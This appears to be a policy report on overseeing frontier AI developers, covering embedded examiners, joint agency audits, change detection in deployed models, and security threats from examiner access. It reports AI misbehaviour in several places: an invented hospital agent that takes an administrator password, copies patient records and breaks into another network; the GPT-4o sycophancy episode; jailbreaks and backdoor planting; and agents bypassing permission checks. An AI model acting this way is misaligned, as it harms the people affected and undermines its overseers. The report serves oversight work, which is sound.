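METR discloses in a footnote to its OpenAI report that its work depends on good relationships with companies. It also knew that the report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in after future incidents, and this affected its judgment calls in drafting, editing and redaction. METR stands by its conclusions. The report is unflattering to OpenAI, which suggests that the effect was limited, but readers can't know what an investigator without these concerns would have written.

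One reply is to rotate examiners before they become too attached, as happens with resident nuclear inspectors. But each newcomer needs time to learn a developer's systems, and few people are qualified. If METR still has about 30 staff, as Gardhouse and colleagues reported, a fifth of them are already on its team at Anthropic. Cooling-off periods, which make examiners wait before joining a company they have examined, are easier to arrange. Certain senior American bank examiners must wait a year, and OpenAI's protocols for its assessors include such periods. But these rules could deter recruits, because frontier developers are among the main employers in the field.

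Charnock et al. also suggest that colleagues who work outside the developer periodically review the embedded team's findings. This is cheaper than rotation and keeps the team's knowledge in place. It works best if the reviewers can see the unredacted evidence, which the company would have to permit. Overlapping examinations would also help. Apollo and METR will both look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's training, so a lenient report from one could stand out if the other's is critical.

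It helps to agree on terms in advance, when neither side knows what the examiners will find. A developer is more likely to accept a narrow definition of confidential information then than when a damaging report is waiting for approval. Agreeing early also means the examiners don't have to negotiate redactions with people they work beside every day.

Even good terms don't settle what happens when a developer fails to act on a serious warning. Transluce can take disputes to OpenAI's executives and then to the Safety and Security Committee, the board committee that will receive Transluce's full report. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign critical of OpenAI's restructuring, says the committee can supposedly halt a model's release. If it can, Transluce's findings will reach people with the power to act on them, though the committee's members are still part of OpenAI's governance.

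Charnock and colleagues therefore want a way to escalate the most serious unresolved cases to a government body, with a largely unredacted report. They admit this will be hard to establish while hosting examiners is voluntary, because a company that fears a report to the government can decline. They also want individual examiners to have whistleblower protection against retaliation by either the developer or their own employer. A law requiring every large developer to host examiners would remove the option to decline. It would also have to name an agency with the staff to read the reports and the power to act on them.

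## Joint audits by several agencies

A serious warning from inside a developer could concern several agencies at once, such as those responsible for computer security, patients' data and honest advertising. In a joint audit, two or more agencies plan and carry out one examination on shared evidence, and each then reaches its own legal conclusion. Agencies also cooperate in looser ways, which people sometimes call joint:

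- Information sharing means that one agency sends another something it already has, such as a copy of an incident report.
- In a referral, an agency hands a case to another that is better placed to deal with it.
- In parallel investigations, each agency gathers its own evidence about the same events. In October 2026 the European Commission was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about attacks by their models. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) had separately subpoenaed both companies, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026).
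- Recognition means accepting another body's result without repeating the work, as aviation regulators often do with each other's aircraft approvals.

### One examination instead of many

No single agency has the expertise to examine everything a frontier model might do. People who test for hacking ability rarely know much virology. A privacy regulator can judge whether a company was allowed to use patients' records, but may have nobody who can run the model. A financial regulator would worry about thousands of trading agents making the same mistake at once, a risk the other agencies might never think to test for.

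A joint audit could also spare the developer from answering the same questions repeatedly. Its engineers would restore an old checkpoint and explain the logs only once. RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* points out that developers currently set access terms case by case for different outsiders. Each new agency therefore means another negotiation.

Pooling results also makes them more informative. Suppose three agencies each run 1,000 tests without a failure. Each agency alone can rule out a failure rate above about 0.3%, with 95% confidence. With all 3,000 tests, they can rule out a rate above about 0.1%. But this only works if they test the same version with the same settings and draw their tests from the same pool.

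The savings could easily disappear if every agency adds questions until the joint request is longer than the separate ones would have been. A joint audit would also waste effort on a simple matter, such as whether a company published its safety framework on time. It makes most sense after a serious incident or for a regular review of the largest developers.

### How a joint audit would run

The agencies would first choose a lead agency to set the timetable and act as the developer's main contact. In Europe the obvious choice is the AI Office, because it can demand access to a model. The American testing centre, CAISI, has the technical experience but no power to compel anyone, so it would need a partner with that power.

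The lead would then negotiate a common agreement on which models, records and staff the team has access to, and which agency can use each kind of evidence for what purpose. The developer will care most about how each agency can use the evidence, so the agencies should settle this before they collect any.

Next, the team would set up a shared evidence store for logs, test results and interview notes. It would record who supplied each item and who opened it, and give each file a digital fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the file. Team members would not all have access to every item. The Congressional Research Service warns that collecting sensitive model details in federal systems could make those systems a target, which is a good reason to leave the model's weights on the developer's own machines.

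Each agency would design tests in its own field, and the team would run them all on the same checkpoint. The team would then write one account of the facts, and each agency would apply its own law to that account. A company could break one agency's rules and comply with another's on the same facts.

The agencies also need a rule for disagreement. If they disagree about a fact, any of them could ask for a test to be repeated, and the report would give both views if they still disagreed. Any agency should be free to use its own emergency powers after telling the others, because otherwise the slowest member could delay an urgent response.

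### An agent inside two hospitals

Suppose an American developer supplies an AI agent to a hospital group with hospitals in Ohio and Ireland. The group asks the agent to clear a backlog of appointments. When the agent can't open a database in Ohio, it finds an administrator's password in an old file and copies 40,000 patient records while looking for the right table. It then gets into the Irish hospital's systems through the group's network and overloads a server, which delays operations for a day.

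This is invented, but agents have done similar things. The UK AI Security Institute paused its riskiest hacking tests after agents in one test acted against real people and systems, according to its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). It resumed most testing only after tightening controls on internet access and adding live monitoring.

| Who | What they need to find out | Evidence they need most |
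| --- | --- | --- |
| The two countries' cybersecurity agencies | Whether the agent still has a way in, and whether other hospitals are exposed | Network logs, the password and the route it took |
| Ireland's Data Protection Commission and the US health department | Whose records the agent copied, and whether the hospitals had protected them properly | The list of patients, access settings, and when staff noticed |
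| The EU AI Office | Whether the developer had assessed and reduced this kind of risk | The model version, earlier test results and monitoring alerts |
| A testing body such as CAISSI | Whether the model would do it again | The same checkpoint and tools, and a copy of the network with no real patients in it |
| The FTC | Whether the developer misled its customers | Advertising, contracts, and what its staff knew |
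| Police in both countries | Whether a person told the agent to do it | Account records and the full instructions, kept to a standard that courts accept |

All of them need the agent's activity log. Only the health and privacy regulators need patients' names, so the store can hold a version of the log with the names replaced by codes. Only the AI Office and the testing body need the model.

The testing body might rerun the task 1,000 times and see the agent take the password in 40 runs. That 4% rate would be useful to nearly everyone, and no agency could calculate it from the hospital's records. The agencies could still differ in their legal findings. The Irish regulator might penalise the hospital group for leaving a password in an unprotected file, while the FTC might find no violation because the developer had clearly warned customers to limit what the agent could access.

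The agencies could learn of the breach weeks apart. The Irish regulator would normally hear within 72 hours, but American rules give a hospital up to 60 days to report a large breach of patient records. If the agencies worked separately, the last to ask might find that the developer had retired the checkpoint and deleted the logs. The first agency to hear should therefore ask the developer and the hospitals to preserve all evidence, without waiting for the others.

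### The European Central Bank's joint supervisory teams

This arrangement is most developed in bank supervision. The European Central Bank (ECB) has directly supervised the euro area's largest banks, more than 100 of them, since November 2014. Each bank has a joint supervisory team of ECB staff and supervisors from the countries where the bank operates.

An ECB coordinator, generally from outside the bank's home country, leads the team. National authorities appoint sub-coordinators, who can instruct their own colleagues as long as they don't contradict the coordinator. The team plans the year's supervision, follows the bank day to day, and prepares decisions for the ECB's Supervisory Board, where every participating country has a seat. The board can settle disagreements within a team, and it normally decides by majority vote. Its draft decisions take effect unless the ECB's Governing Council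 objects.

The system had problems at first. The European Court of Auditors found in 2016 that the ECB relied heavily on national authorities for staff and had too little control over who they sent. An AI audit team would be just as dependent if it borrowed its specialists from other agencies.

AI regulators could copy the coordinator, the mixed team and the route to a decision. The legislation behind them would be harder to reproduce. It gives the ECB the final say and requires national authorities to cooperate. The ECB's teams also cover many countries but only one field, and consumer protection, for example, is outside their remit. A joint audit of the hospital breach would have to cover several countries and several fields, which is much harder.

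### What American agencies have done together

No group of agencies appears to have carried out a full joint audit of a frontier developer by early December 2026. The closest American arrangement is the Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS) Taskforce, which the centre now called CAISSI set up in November 2024. According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce*, the founding members included the Defense Department, the National Security Agency (NSA), the Energy Department with ten of its laboratories, the Department of Homeland Security and the National Institutes of Health. They planned to develop tests together and carry out joint risk assessments and red-teaming.

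TRAINS continued after the change of administration and by May 2026 had participants from more than ten agencies. In slides from March, NIST (2026) described the centre as the government's "central hub" for testing models. TRAINS therefore covers the specialist-testing part of a joint audit, at least for national security. But none of the members NIST named is a privacy, consumer or financial regulator, and the taskforce was set up to test models, not to check whether companies keep their promises.

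NIST's announcements describe TRAINS's members and plans but give no results, so outsiders cannot easily tell what it has achieved. That is unlikely to change soon, because in June 2026 the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, told the centre to stop publishing reports on advanced models, according to *Federal AI Testing Body Limits Public Findings Amid National Security Concerns* (Miller, 2026).

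A newer White House task force, the Super Intelligence Force, could coordinate agencies at a higher level. It adopted its charter on 15 October 2026 and has 120 days, until about 12 February 2027, to work out how the government should handle AI. *White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026) reports that it has commissioned a study of three areas: cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biosecurity and dual-use applications, and "model control and accountability". One of its leaders, the defence undersecretary Emil Michael, will build a system for companies to report hacks, jailbreaks and other problems, according to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026).

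This would help agencies share information, but nobody has announced plans for the task force to examine a developer. Geller (2026) notes in *White House AI task force faces expertise, partnership challenges* that the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps hospitals and other essential services defend themselves, has no visible part in the task force. This is odd because CISA would be one of the first agencies to get involved if an agent broke into the hospital in Ohio.

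### Tests shared between countries

The American and British institutes jointly tested two models in late 2024, an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1. Each institute ran its own tests, but they published one joint report on each model. The American institute got past Claude's built-in safeguards in most of its attempts. It also found that o1 could solve 45% of 40 public hacking challenges, while the best comparison model solved 35%. Both companies saw findings before release. These were joint evaluations rather than audits, because the institutes did not judge whether either model was safe to release or how well either company managed its risks.

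More countries have taken part in exercises run by a ten-member international network of AI institutes. The first exercise, in November 2024, tested Meta's Llama 3.1, whose weights are public, so the testers didn't need Meta to grant them access. They found that small differences in test setup could change the scores.

In the second joint testing exercise, the testers checked how well models follow safety rules in different languages (Australia's Department of Industry, *Improving international testing of foundation AI models*, 2025). In the third, they tested agents, covering leaks of sensitive information, fraud and cybersecurity (Australia's Department of Industry, *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains*, 2025). The EU AI Office was one of three members that ran the cybersecurity part (European Commission, *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise*,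 2025).

UK AISI says these exercises are meant to refine best practices for testing. Agencies need common methods before they can pool results. The United States belongs to the network but is not on the published lists of participants for the second and third exercises. It hosted a meeting of the members in December 2025, and two months later the network published a list of good practices and open questions. NIST promised when it announced the list that the American centre would keep advocating for US interests in the network.

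### Joint investigations by privacy and consumer regulators

Privacy regulators have come closer to a joint audit. In June 2024 the British and Canadian privacy commissioners opened a joint investigation of 23andMe, a genetic testing company, after hackers obtained customers' data. They shared the factual work, reached separate legal conclusions, and announced their findings together a year later. The British commissioner fined the company £2.31 million, while the Canadian commissioner, who had no power to impose a fine, found that it had broken Canadian law.

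In May 2023, Canada's federal privacy commissioner and three provincial counterparts also began a joint investigation into whether OpenAI had valid consent to use Canadians' personal information, among other questions. But all four were privacy regulators, and the investigation did not cover dangerous capabilities.

EU data protection law also allows joint investigations, but for ChatGPT the national authorities coordinated more loosely through a taskforce they formed in 2023. The taskforce produced a common questionnaire and some preliminary views, while each authority kept its own case.

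The EU's rule for settling disagreements between national authorities has had more effect. One authority leads a cross-border case, others can object to its draft decision, and a board of all the authorities settles any dispute they can't resolve. Ireland proposed fining WhatsApp between €30 million and €50 million for failing to explain how it used people's data. Other authorities objected, the board told Ireland to reconsider, and the fine in 2021 was €225 million. The rule prevented a lenient lead authority from setting the fine alone, although the dispute added months to the case.

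Consumer authorities have had some success without a formal decision. After they took joint action against Airbnb in 2018, the company agreed to show European customers the full price of a stay, including compulsory fees. The authorities could check that by looking at the company's website, but they would need much more technical help to confirm that a developer had fixed an AI agent.

### Secret results and secrecy laws

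U.S. officials may or may not tell a developer how its model did on the NSA's classified hacking benchmark, according to Breaking Defense's *Trump executive order on AI gives central role to NSA*. If they withhold the result from the developer, they are unlikely to put it in a data store that Irish officials can access. Regulators would also struggle to base a public penalty on a result that the developer can't see or challenge.

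The agencies could partly solve this by writing two reports, a classified one for staff with clearance and a plain summary for the rest. In the hospital case, the summary could state that the model can find and use stolen passwords without revealing the test that showed it. To make a legal finding, an agency would probably need to reproduce the result with an unclassified test.

Secrecy laws cover unclassified material as well. It can be a crime for American officials to disclose a company's trade secrets without legal authority, or for staff of Britain's privacy regulator to disclose confidential information. A developer can agree to let agencies share its own secrets, but it can't consent for 40,000 patients, which is another reason to take names out of the shared log.

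### When cooperation leads to a penalty

In October 2026, the Super Intelligence Force told AI companies that they must report security incidents, after Anthropic disclosed that a test model had submitted 20 visa applications through a public government form. The task force called reporting a national security obligation but named no penalties (Aydogan, 2026, *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure*). The FTC's subpoenas became public the same month. A company lawyer could reasonably worry that the FTC would use a frank report to the task force as evidence, and advise the company to write as little as possible.

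American law gives the company limited protection. In *United States v. Kordel* (1970), the Supreme Court let prosecutors use answers that a company had given in a civil case. The Court suggested that it might have ruled differently if the government had brought the civil case only to gather evidence for the prosecution.

Aviation has a partial solution in which pilots report safety problems to a system run by NASA, which removes their names. The aviation regulator has agreed not to use the reports for enforcement, unless they concern accidents or crimes. A joint audit could similarly protect an early, honest report while leaving regulators free to penalise the underlying conduct if they prove it from other evidence. Protecting everything in the shared store would go too far, because a developer could then put its most damaging records there to keep them out of court.

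### Agencies and governments with different aims

Even agencies that trust each other may want to handle the same case differently. After the hospital breach, privacy regulators would want patients told quickly, while police might ask for a delay until they knew whether a person was behind the breach. Testers would want to keep the full logs for years, and privacy regulators would want them deleted once the case was over. A lead agency can arrange compromises, but it can't override another agency's legal duties.

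Governments may also be unwilling to let foreign officials test their companies' models. Stan (2026), in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*, reports that in September 2026 the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give new models to UK AISI until the US government had tested them. An official said the aim was to secure American systems first. Anthropic therefore appears to have been following its government's wishes when it withheld Mythos 5.1 from UK AISI.

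The administration dropped the request within weeks, according to a Telegraph report relayed by The Straits Times in *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026). On 12 October, Britain's AI Security Institute named CAISSI as a testing partner in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026). The partnership benefits both sides, but the episode showed how quickly one government can interrupt it.

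If a government won't give a foreign agency access to a model, its own testers could run that agency's tests and send back the results. This would have let UK AISI learn something about Mythos 5.1 without access to it. But UK AISI would have had to trust the Americans to run the tests properly and report every failure, and it couldn't have adapted its tests to the model's answers, as a good red-teamer would.

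## Tracking a deployed model over time

A joint audit describes a model as it was when the agencies examined it, but people may use the product for another year while the developer keeps changing it. Post-deployment tracking measures the product during that time, using repeated tests through the public interface, the developer's usage records, and incident reports.

### Tests, usage records and incident reports

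Anyone with a customer account can run repeated tests. The questions stay the same, so a difference between two rounds can't come from a change in what users ask. *DelusionEval* (2026) ran the same test on successive GPT models. The rate of delusion-related behaviour rose from 32.3% with GPT-4 Turbo to about 50% with GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, then fell to 15.6% with GPT-5.4. A regulator who had tested only the oldest and newest models would have seen an improvement and missed the higher rates in between.

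Tests cover only what testers think to ask, and testers may not be using the same product as the public. In *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026) ran 56 long conversations in which an AI model played a user with delusional or conspiratorial ideas, some in the ChatGPT app and some through the API, the programming interface that OpenAI provides for testing the same models. GPT-4o suggested outside help 40 times as often in the app, and its bad behaviour was nearly twice as intense through the API. With GPT-5 the gap was smaller and in the opposite direction, so testers can't correct for it with a fixed adjustment. Most researchers use the API because testing the app is slow and expensive.

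Usage records show what people ask for, including things nobody thought to test, and are large enough to contain rare failures. But the developer holds them, and Kirgis and colleagues note that outsiders have to take companies' published analyses at face value. The records also rarely show what a user did after closing the app.

Developers can't read millions of conversations, so they use automated classifiers to find the harmful ones. Suppose 1,000 of 10 million conversations are harmful, and a classifier finds 90% of them while wrongly flagging 1% of the rest. It would flag 900 harmful conversations and about 100,000 harmless ones. Someone would still have to read a sample of the flagged conversations to estimate how many are harmful.

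Incident reports can reveal real-world harm that neither tests nor chat records would show. However, legal reporting duties cover only serious events, and someone has to connect the harm to the model. Reports also don't include how many people used the product safely. If a regulator receives 50 reports in March and 100 in August, the model may have become more dangerous, its users may have doubled, or a news story may have prompted more people to report.

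### Whether the model is what changed

Harmful answers can increase for several reasons besides a new version of the model. Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026) report in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* that rogue employees or bad updates altered the standing instructions of Grok, the chatbot on X, three times in 2025. The same year, faults in the systems that run Claude degraded its answers for weeks before Anthropic found them. At their peak, these faults affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4. New tools can also change a model's behaviour, since a web browser, for example, exposes it to material it has never seen.

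A deployed model's users also change over time. *How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?* (2026) examined real conversations from four countries, including those of 240 people who had asked both GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 health questions. The study flagged safety problems in 19.0% of these people's conversations with GPT-5 and 27.8% of their conversations with GPT-5.1. Comparing the same people is better than comparing two different groups, but they used GPT-5.1 later and may have had different health problems by then. The study therefore claims only that risk did not fall as OpenAI upgraded ChatGPT.

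An examiner who can still run the old version can separate these causes. Suppose usage records show harmful answers rising from 2% in March to 4% in August. The examiner takes a sample of requests from each month and gives both samples to both versions, with these invented results:

| | March requests | August requests |
| --- | --- | --- |
| March version | 2.0% | 3.6% |
| August version | 2.3% | 4.0% |

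Even the March version does much worse on the August requests, so most of the increase comes from the requests. The examiner could then swap the instructions or tools in the same way, one at a time. These comparisons only work if the developer has kept the old version and its instructions, filters and settings.

### From a fixed set of prompts to an alarm

Change detection has five steps:

1. Choose a fixed set of prompts for each behaviour, and decide in advance which answers count as harmful.
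2. Collect a baseline of answers from a known version, and record its instructions, tools and settings.
3. Put the same prompts to the product at regular intervals, several times each.
4. Calculate how often an unchanged model would produce a difference as large as the one observed.
5. Raise an alarm if that probability is below a threshold set beforehand.

Suppose a regulator wants to notice if the harmful-answer rate doubles from 2% to 4%. It accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm when nothing has changed, and wants an 80% chance (called the power of the test) of catching a real doubling. If p₁ and p₂ are the two rates, the number of answers it needs from each period is roughly:

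n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²

The 7.85 comes from the choice of 5% and 80%. With rates of 2% and 4%, the formula gives about 1,140 answers per period, of which about 23 would be harmful in the first period and 46 in the second. Rarer harms require far more answers, about 118,000 per period to detect a rise from 0.02% to 0.04%.

A regulator would want to track many behaviours. If it tests 200 of them every week at the 5% level and none has changed, it will get about ten false alarms a week. The simplest remedy is to divide the 5% by 200, which reduces false alarms to about one every 20 weeks. To keep the same power, the regulator would then need about 2,940 answers per behaviour instead of 1,140.

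The regulator could also keep the looser threshold and retest after each alarm. Only about one false alarm in 20 would recur in a second, independent test, but both tests would detect a real doubling only 64% of the time. The second test also needs fresh baseline answers, which nobody can collect once the old version is gone, so the regulator should set some aside at the start.

If the harmful rate rises by a tenth of a percentage point each week, it will double from 2% to 4% in 20 weeks, but comparing each week with the last will rarely detect the rise. The regulator should therefore also compare each week with the original baseline, or keep a running total of small deviations until the total is large enough to detect.

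These calculations assume that the answers are independent. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, wrote six rewordings of each question but treated the question, not the rewording, as the independent unit. Kaplan cites research showing that typical evaluations understate their margin of error by 40% to 60%. If the true margin were twice the reported one, a test at the 5% level would raise a false alarm about a third of the time, or about 65 times a week across 200 behaviours.

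Kaplan also recommends first comparing two samples from the same unchanged model to see how much apparent change is only noise. When a test finds no change, the tester should state how large a change the test could have missed.

### The 2023 dispute over GPT-4

*How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023), the best-known study of change in a deployed model, compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. In the most striking result, GPT-4 correctly identified 97.6% of 500 primes in March and only 2.4% in June, according to Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time*. Many users already suspected that OpenAI had made GPT-4 worse to save money, and they took the study as proof.

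A rebuttal, *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, pointed out that every number in the test was prime, so a model that always answered "prime" would have scored 100%. When the critics tried 500 composite (non-prime) numbers, they found that the March version almost always answered "prime" and the June version almost always answered "composite", both without really checking. The study had also marked GPT-4's code as worse because the June version surrounded it with explanatory text, but had not tested whether the code itself was correct. The critics concluded that GPT-4's behaviour had changed but that the study had not shown any loss of capability.

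In a later version of the study, Chen and colleagues added 500 composites, and GPT-4's accuracy still fell, from 84.0% to 51.1%. But these composites were easier than those used by the critics, who had left out any number with a factor below 30. About two-thirds of the composites in the study's range end in an even digit or a 5, so a model can identify them from the last digit alone. If the March version still recognised 97.6% of the primes, it must have got about 70% of the composites right, barely more than it could have by checking the last digit. The revised figures therefore don't show that GPT-4 had lost a real ability to test for primes.

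The change in behaviour still mattered because the June version often ignored a request to reason step by step, which could break software that depended on the steps. The programmer Simon Willison doubted that GPT-4 had got worse, but thought the lack of release notes might matter more. He complained that developers could not build dependable software on a platform that changed without explanation (Willison, 2023). But the study could not show that OpenAI was changing models secretly, because OpenAI had offered the March and June versions as separate products.

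### Changes that nobody announced

Newer methods check whether a model has changed while its name stayed the same. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) sent the letter "x" to 189 commercial services every hour for more than four months and recorded the probabilities each model gave to possible first words of its reply. These probabilities vary even when nothing has changed, so the researchers compared averages from adjacent 24-hour periods. They flagged a change only when the difference was large and at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average for that service.

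The researchers found 37 suspected changes. At GPT-4.1's prices, a year of hourly checks would cost 14 cents, compared with $146 for an earlier method that compares longer answers. In laboratory tests, the method detected a single step of extra training. But nobody knows how many of the 37 alarms were correct. When the researchers asked four providers about earlier alarms, two didn't reply and two declined to give details.

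Only 23% of the reachable services on one large marketplace revealed word probabilities. The 2026 method from Chauvin and colleagues needs only the text of the reply. It looks for prompts on which a model is almost evenly split between two first words. With the model's randomness setting at its minimum, most prompts always produce the same first word, but these can produce either. Even a small change to the model can make one of the two words clearly more likely. The researchers find these prompts by sending random prompts three times each and keeping those that get different replies. The method costs about a thirtieth as much as earlier ones that rely on text alone.

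A regulator could run checks like these every hour and start a full behavioural test when one raises an alarm. The full test is necessary because new server hardware can set off the alarm as easily as a new model can, and the alarm doesn't show whether the change is harmful.

Some changes are very large. Kirgis and colleagues compared their October 2025 results for GPT-5 with an earlier team's results from August, using the same 14 opening prompts and the same model name in the programming interface. In August the model showed roughly ten times as much bad behaviour as good, but by October the balance had reversed. OpenAI can point that name at newer versions, so it broke no promise, but a regulator relying on the August results would have had a badly outdated picture of the model's behaviour.

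Behavioural tests can also miss changes in a model. Kaplan trained a small reasoning model, Qwen3.5-9B, on medical advice and varied how much of it was subtly harmful. When the model reasoned before answering, it behaved as it did after training on correct advice, even when three-quarters of the training advice was harmful. With reasoning switched off, it behaved worse as the harmful share grew. Kaplan deliberately altered one small model, so the effect may be weaker elsewhere. Still, customers often turn reasoning down to save money, and testing both settings costs little.

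### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished rolling out an update to GPT-4o that made ChatGPT noticeably more sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the company missed the problem. Its tests before release generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update liked it. Some expert testers felt that something was slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy and went ahead. It later concluded that several changes had combined to cause the problem, including a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers.

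Usage data was misleading before the release because people tend to like being flattered. A regulator who saw only the ratings would have thought the update was an improvement. Test prompts about sycophancy might have caught the problem, but only if someone had thought to include them.

OpenAI monitored early use and feedback after the release, and by Sunday it knew the model was misbehaving. OpenAI changed the standing instructions that night and began restoring the old version on Monday, which took about a day. In less than a week, users had the new model with two different sets of instructions. A regulator who tested ChatGPT every Wednesday would have found the old version on both 23 and 30 April and seen nothing wrong.

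OpenAI had not announced the update beforehand because it expected the effects to be subtle. It has since promised to announce even subtle updates and explain their known limitations. Such notices would help a regulator decide when to test, although a notice of this update would have described the change OpenAI intended, which differed from the actual change.

### What drug regulators can require after approval

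Drug regulators have long had to look for harms that trials before approval missed. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) collects reports of suspected side effects, which companies must pass on. FDA's *Postmarketing Studies and Clinical Trials* (2019), a draft guidance document, lists several limits of these reports: many harms go unreported, publicity brings in extra reports, and the database does not record how many people took the drug. Reports work best for rare, distinctive reactions that occur soon after a patient starts treatment. Similar reports about chatbots would tend to miss a user who becomes dependent over several months.

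A 2007 law required the FDA to search for risks actively, and the agency has since also built Sentinel, a system for searching insurance claims and other health records. In April 2024 it covered 128.7 million people whose records were still being updated, according to the Sentinel Operations Center's *An Assessment of the Sentinel System (2022 to 2024)* (2025). Between 2022 and 2024 the FDA used it to evaluate 11 new safety signals. One evaluation began with a published case of severe low blood sugar in a baby taking a beta blocker. The FDA checked how often this happened in children, then approved new warnings. Automated searches for unexpected problems have produced two statistically significant alerts, and the FDA dropped both after a preliminary look.

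If the reports and Sentinel aren't enough to assess a serious risk, the FDA can order the company to carry out a study, or a clinical trial if a study wouldn't be enough. It can order these at approval, or later if new safety information appears, and the company must follow a timetable and report its progress. The FDA can also require safety changes to a drug's label and, in some cases, a programme to manage the drug's risks.

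An AI regulator could follow the same sequence, starting with incident reports and searches of usage records and ordering a study only if these left a serious question open. The equivalent of a clinical trial would be an experiment that randomly assigns users to one of two versions of a product. Developers already run such experiments to see which version people prefer. *Certified Safe* (2024) goes further and proposes that a regulator approve the largest models before release, with safety duties that continue afterwards.

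The comparison with drugs is limited because a drug normally keeps the same composition, while a developer can change a model overnight and make last month's study obsolete. The FDA also gets much of its evidence from insurers, who have no stake in defending a particular drug. With AI, the company that sells the product usually also holds the records.

### Who gets to see the conversations

Some existing rules and proposals would give outsiders part of these records. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to see log samples at their second assurance level and above, and the EU's July regulation lets the Commission receive information in near real time once it has grounds to demand it. Neither requires a government to keep a copy of everyone's conversations, but a regulator worried about rare harms might be tempted to ask for one.

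The privacy objection to that is strong. OpenAI acknowledges that people now use ChatGPT for deeply personal advice. Someone who describes an illness, a debt or a crime to a chatbot doesn't expect officials to read it, and removing the name may not help if the story identifies the person. Police or immigration officers might also want records that a regulator collected for safety. Users who feared this would stop discussing sensitive subjects, which would make the records less useful for finding harm.

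Sentinel offers an alternative in which the insurers and other partners keep their own records, convert them to a common format, and run identical programs on them. The FDA describes this as a way to monitor safety while protecting patients' privacy. An AI regulator could likewise write a search for, say, encouragement of self-harm, and have each developer run it and return only the counts. To check that a developer had searched all its records, the regulator could hold test conversations through ordinary accounts and see whether they turned up in the results.

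Even counts can reveal something about an individual if they are small enough. A technique called differential privacy adds random noise to each count, so that nobody can tell whether a particular conversation is in it. With 200 counts a week, one fairly strict setting would typically shift each count by about 200. In a sample of 10,000 conversations, that could hide a rise in harmful ones from 200 to 400. In a sample of 10 million, the same proportional rise would be from 200,000 to 400,000, and the noise would hardly matter. The technique therefore suits common problems in popular products much better than rare ones.

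Counts also can't show why a conversation went wrong. The most reasonable arrangement would use counts for routine tracking and let examiners read a limited sample of conversations, on the developer's premises, when an alarm gives them a specific reason to. Users could also volunteer their conversations, although volunteers may not be typical.

### Internal models and open weights

Tracking is weakest where a regulator can't access the product or its records. A model that a developer uses only internally has no public interface to test, and no customers or journalists to report problems. Kwon and Casper point out that regulators may not know which internal models exist. New York's registration rule will identify developers but not their internal systems, and California has no register.

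Internal models are also hard for the developer's own staff to track. Because the models are constantly retrained, there may be no stable version to use as a baseline. An internal agent may call on other agents and edit the code they depend on, so it is hard to say where the system being tracked begins and ends. Companies often use versions trained to comply with any request, so measuring their refusals would be pointless. It would be more useful to count actions, such as attempts to bypass permission checks, and to save regular checkpoints for comparison.

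Open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, are easy to examine but hard to track once deployed. An examiner can keep an exact copy as a permanent baseline and study its internals without asking anyone for access. But other companies and individuals run their own copies, with their own instructions and filters, and the original developer gets no record of how people use them.

Companies that host open-weight models also change them. In the hourly checks by Chauvin and colleagues, 34 of the 37 suspected changes affected open-weight models. About four-fifths of the services they tracked came from companies that host such models, so open-weight models would probably have accounted for most of the changes anyway. A customer who chooses a model because its weights are public still can't assume that the host is running those weights unaltered. Some hosts train a model further for a specialised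 job, and Kaplan cites research showing that even harmless training data can weaken a model's safety training.

A regulator could test the largest hosts' services, download the most popular modified versions, and ask for incident reports that name the exact version. It would still learn almost nothing about copies running on private computers, and it couldn't recall them if it found a danger. By contrast, inspectors could find the bottles of a poisonous medicine that had begun killing patients in the United States in 1937. *Certified Safe* recounts that the FDA sent out nearly all its inspectors and chemists and retrieved the 234 gallons that remained, though more than 100 people had died by then.

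## Security, secrecy, staff and cost

Examiners need log-ins, confidential records, computing power and other staff to test and track models all year. Developers worry most about the log-ins and records, which could leak. The harder problem for governments is finding the staff and money.

### How access can expose a model

A remote examiner needs a credential, such as a password or digital key, and anyone who steals it gets the same access. Charnock and colleagues point out that stolen credentials are one of the most common ways into an organisation's systems, and that leaked keys can stay valid for months. A thief with a black-box credential can only question the model, but one with a credential that allows fine-tuning could remove the model's refusals or plant a backdoor. Giving an examiner a copy of the weights is riskier still, because a developer can't recall stolen weights the way it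 can cancel a stolen key.

The fullest map of these risks comes from a taskforce at RUSI, the British defence think tank. Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026), in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, drew on 39 experts and three workshops to identify seven threats:

- Model theft: someone copies the weights, or trains an imitation on the model's answers.
- Capability reconstruction: someone learns enough about the developer's methods to build a similar model.
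- Model manipulation: an intruder alters the model itself, so every later user gets the altered version.
- Jailbreak or safety bypass: someone gets past the safeguards without changing the model.
- Accidental exposure: a mistake reveals sensitive material, with no attacker involved.
- Credential compromise: an attacker steals an examiner's log-in.
- Access persistence: an examiner's access stays open after it should have ended, and someone exploits it.

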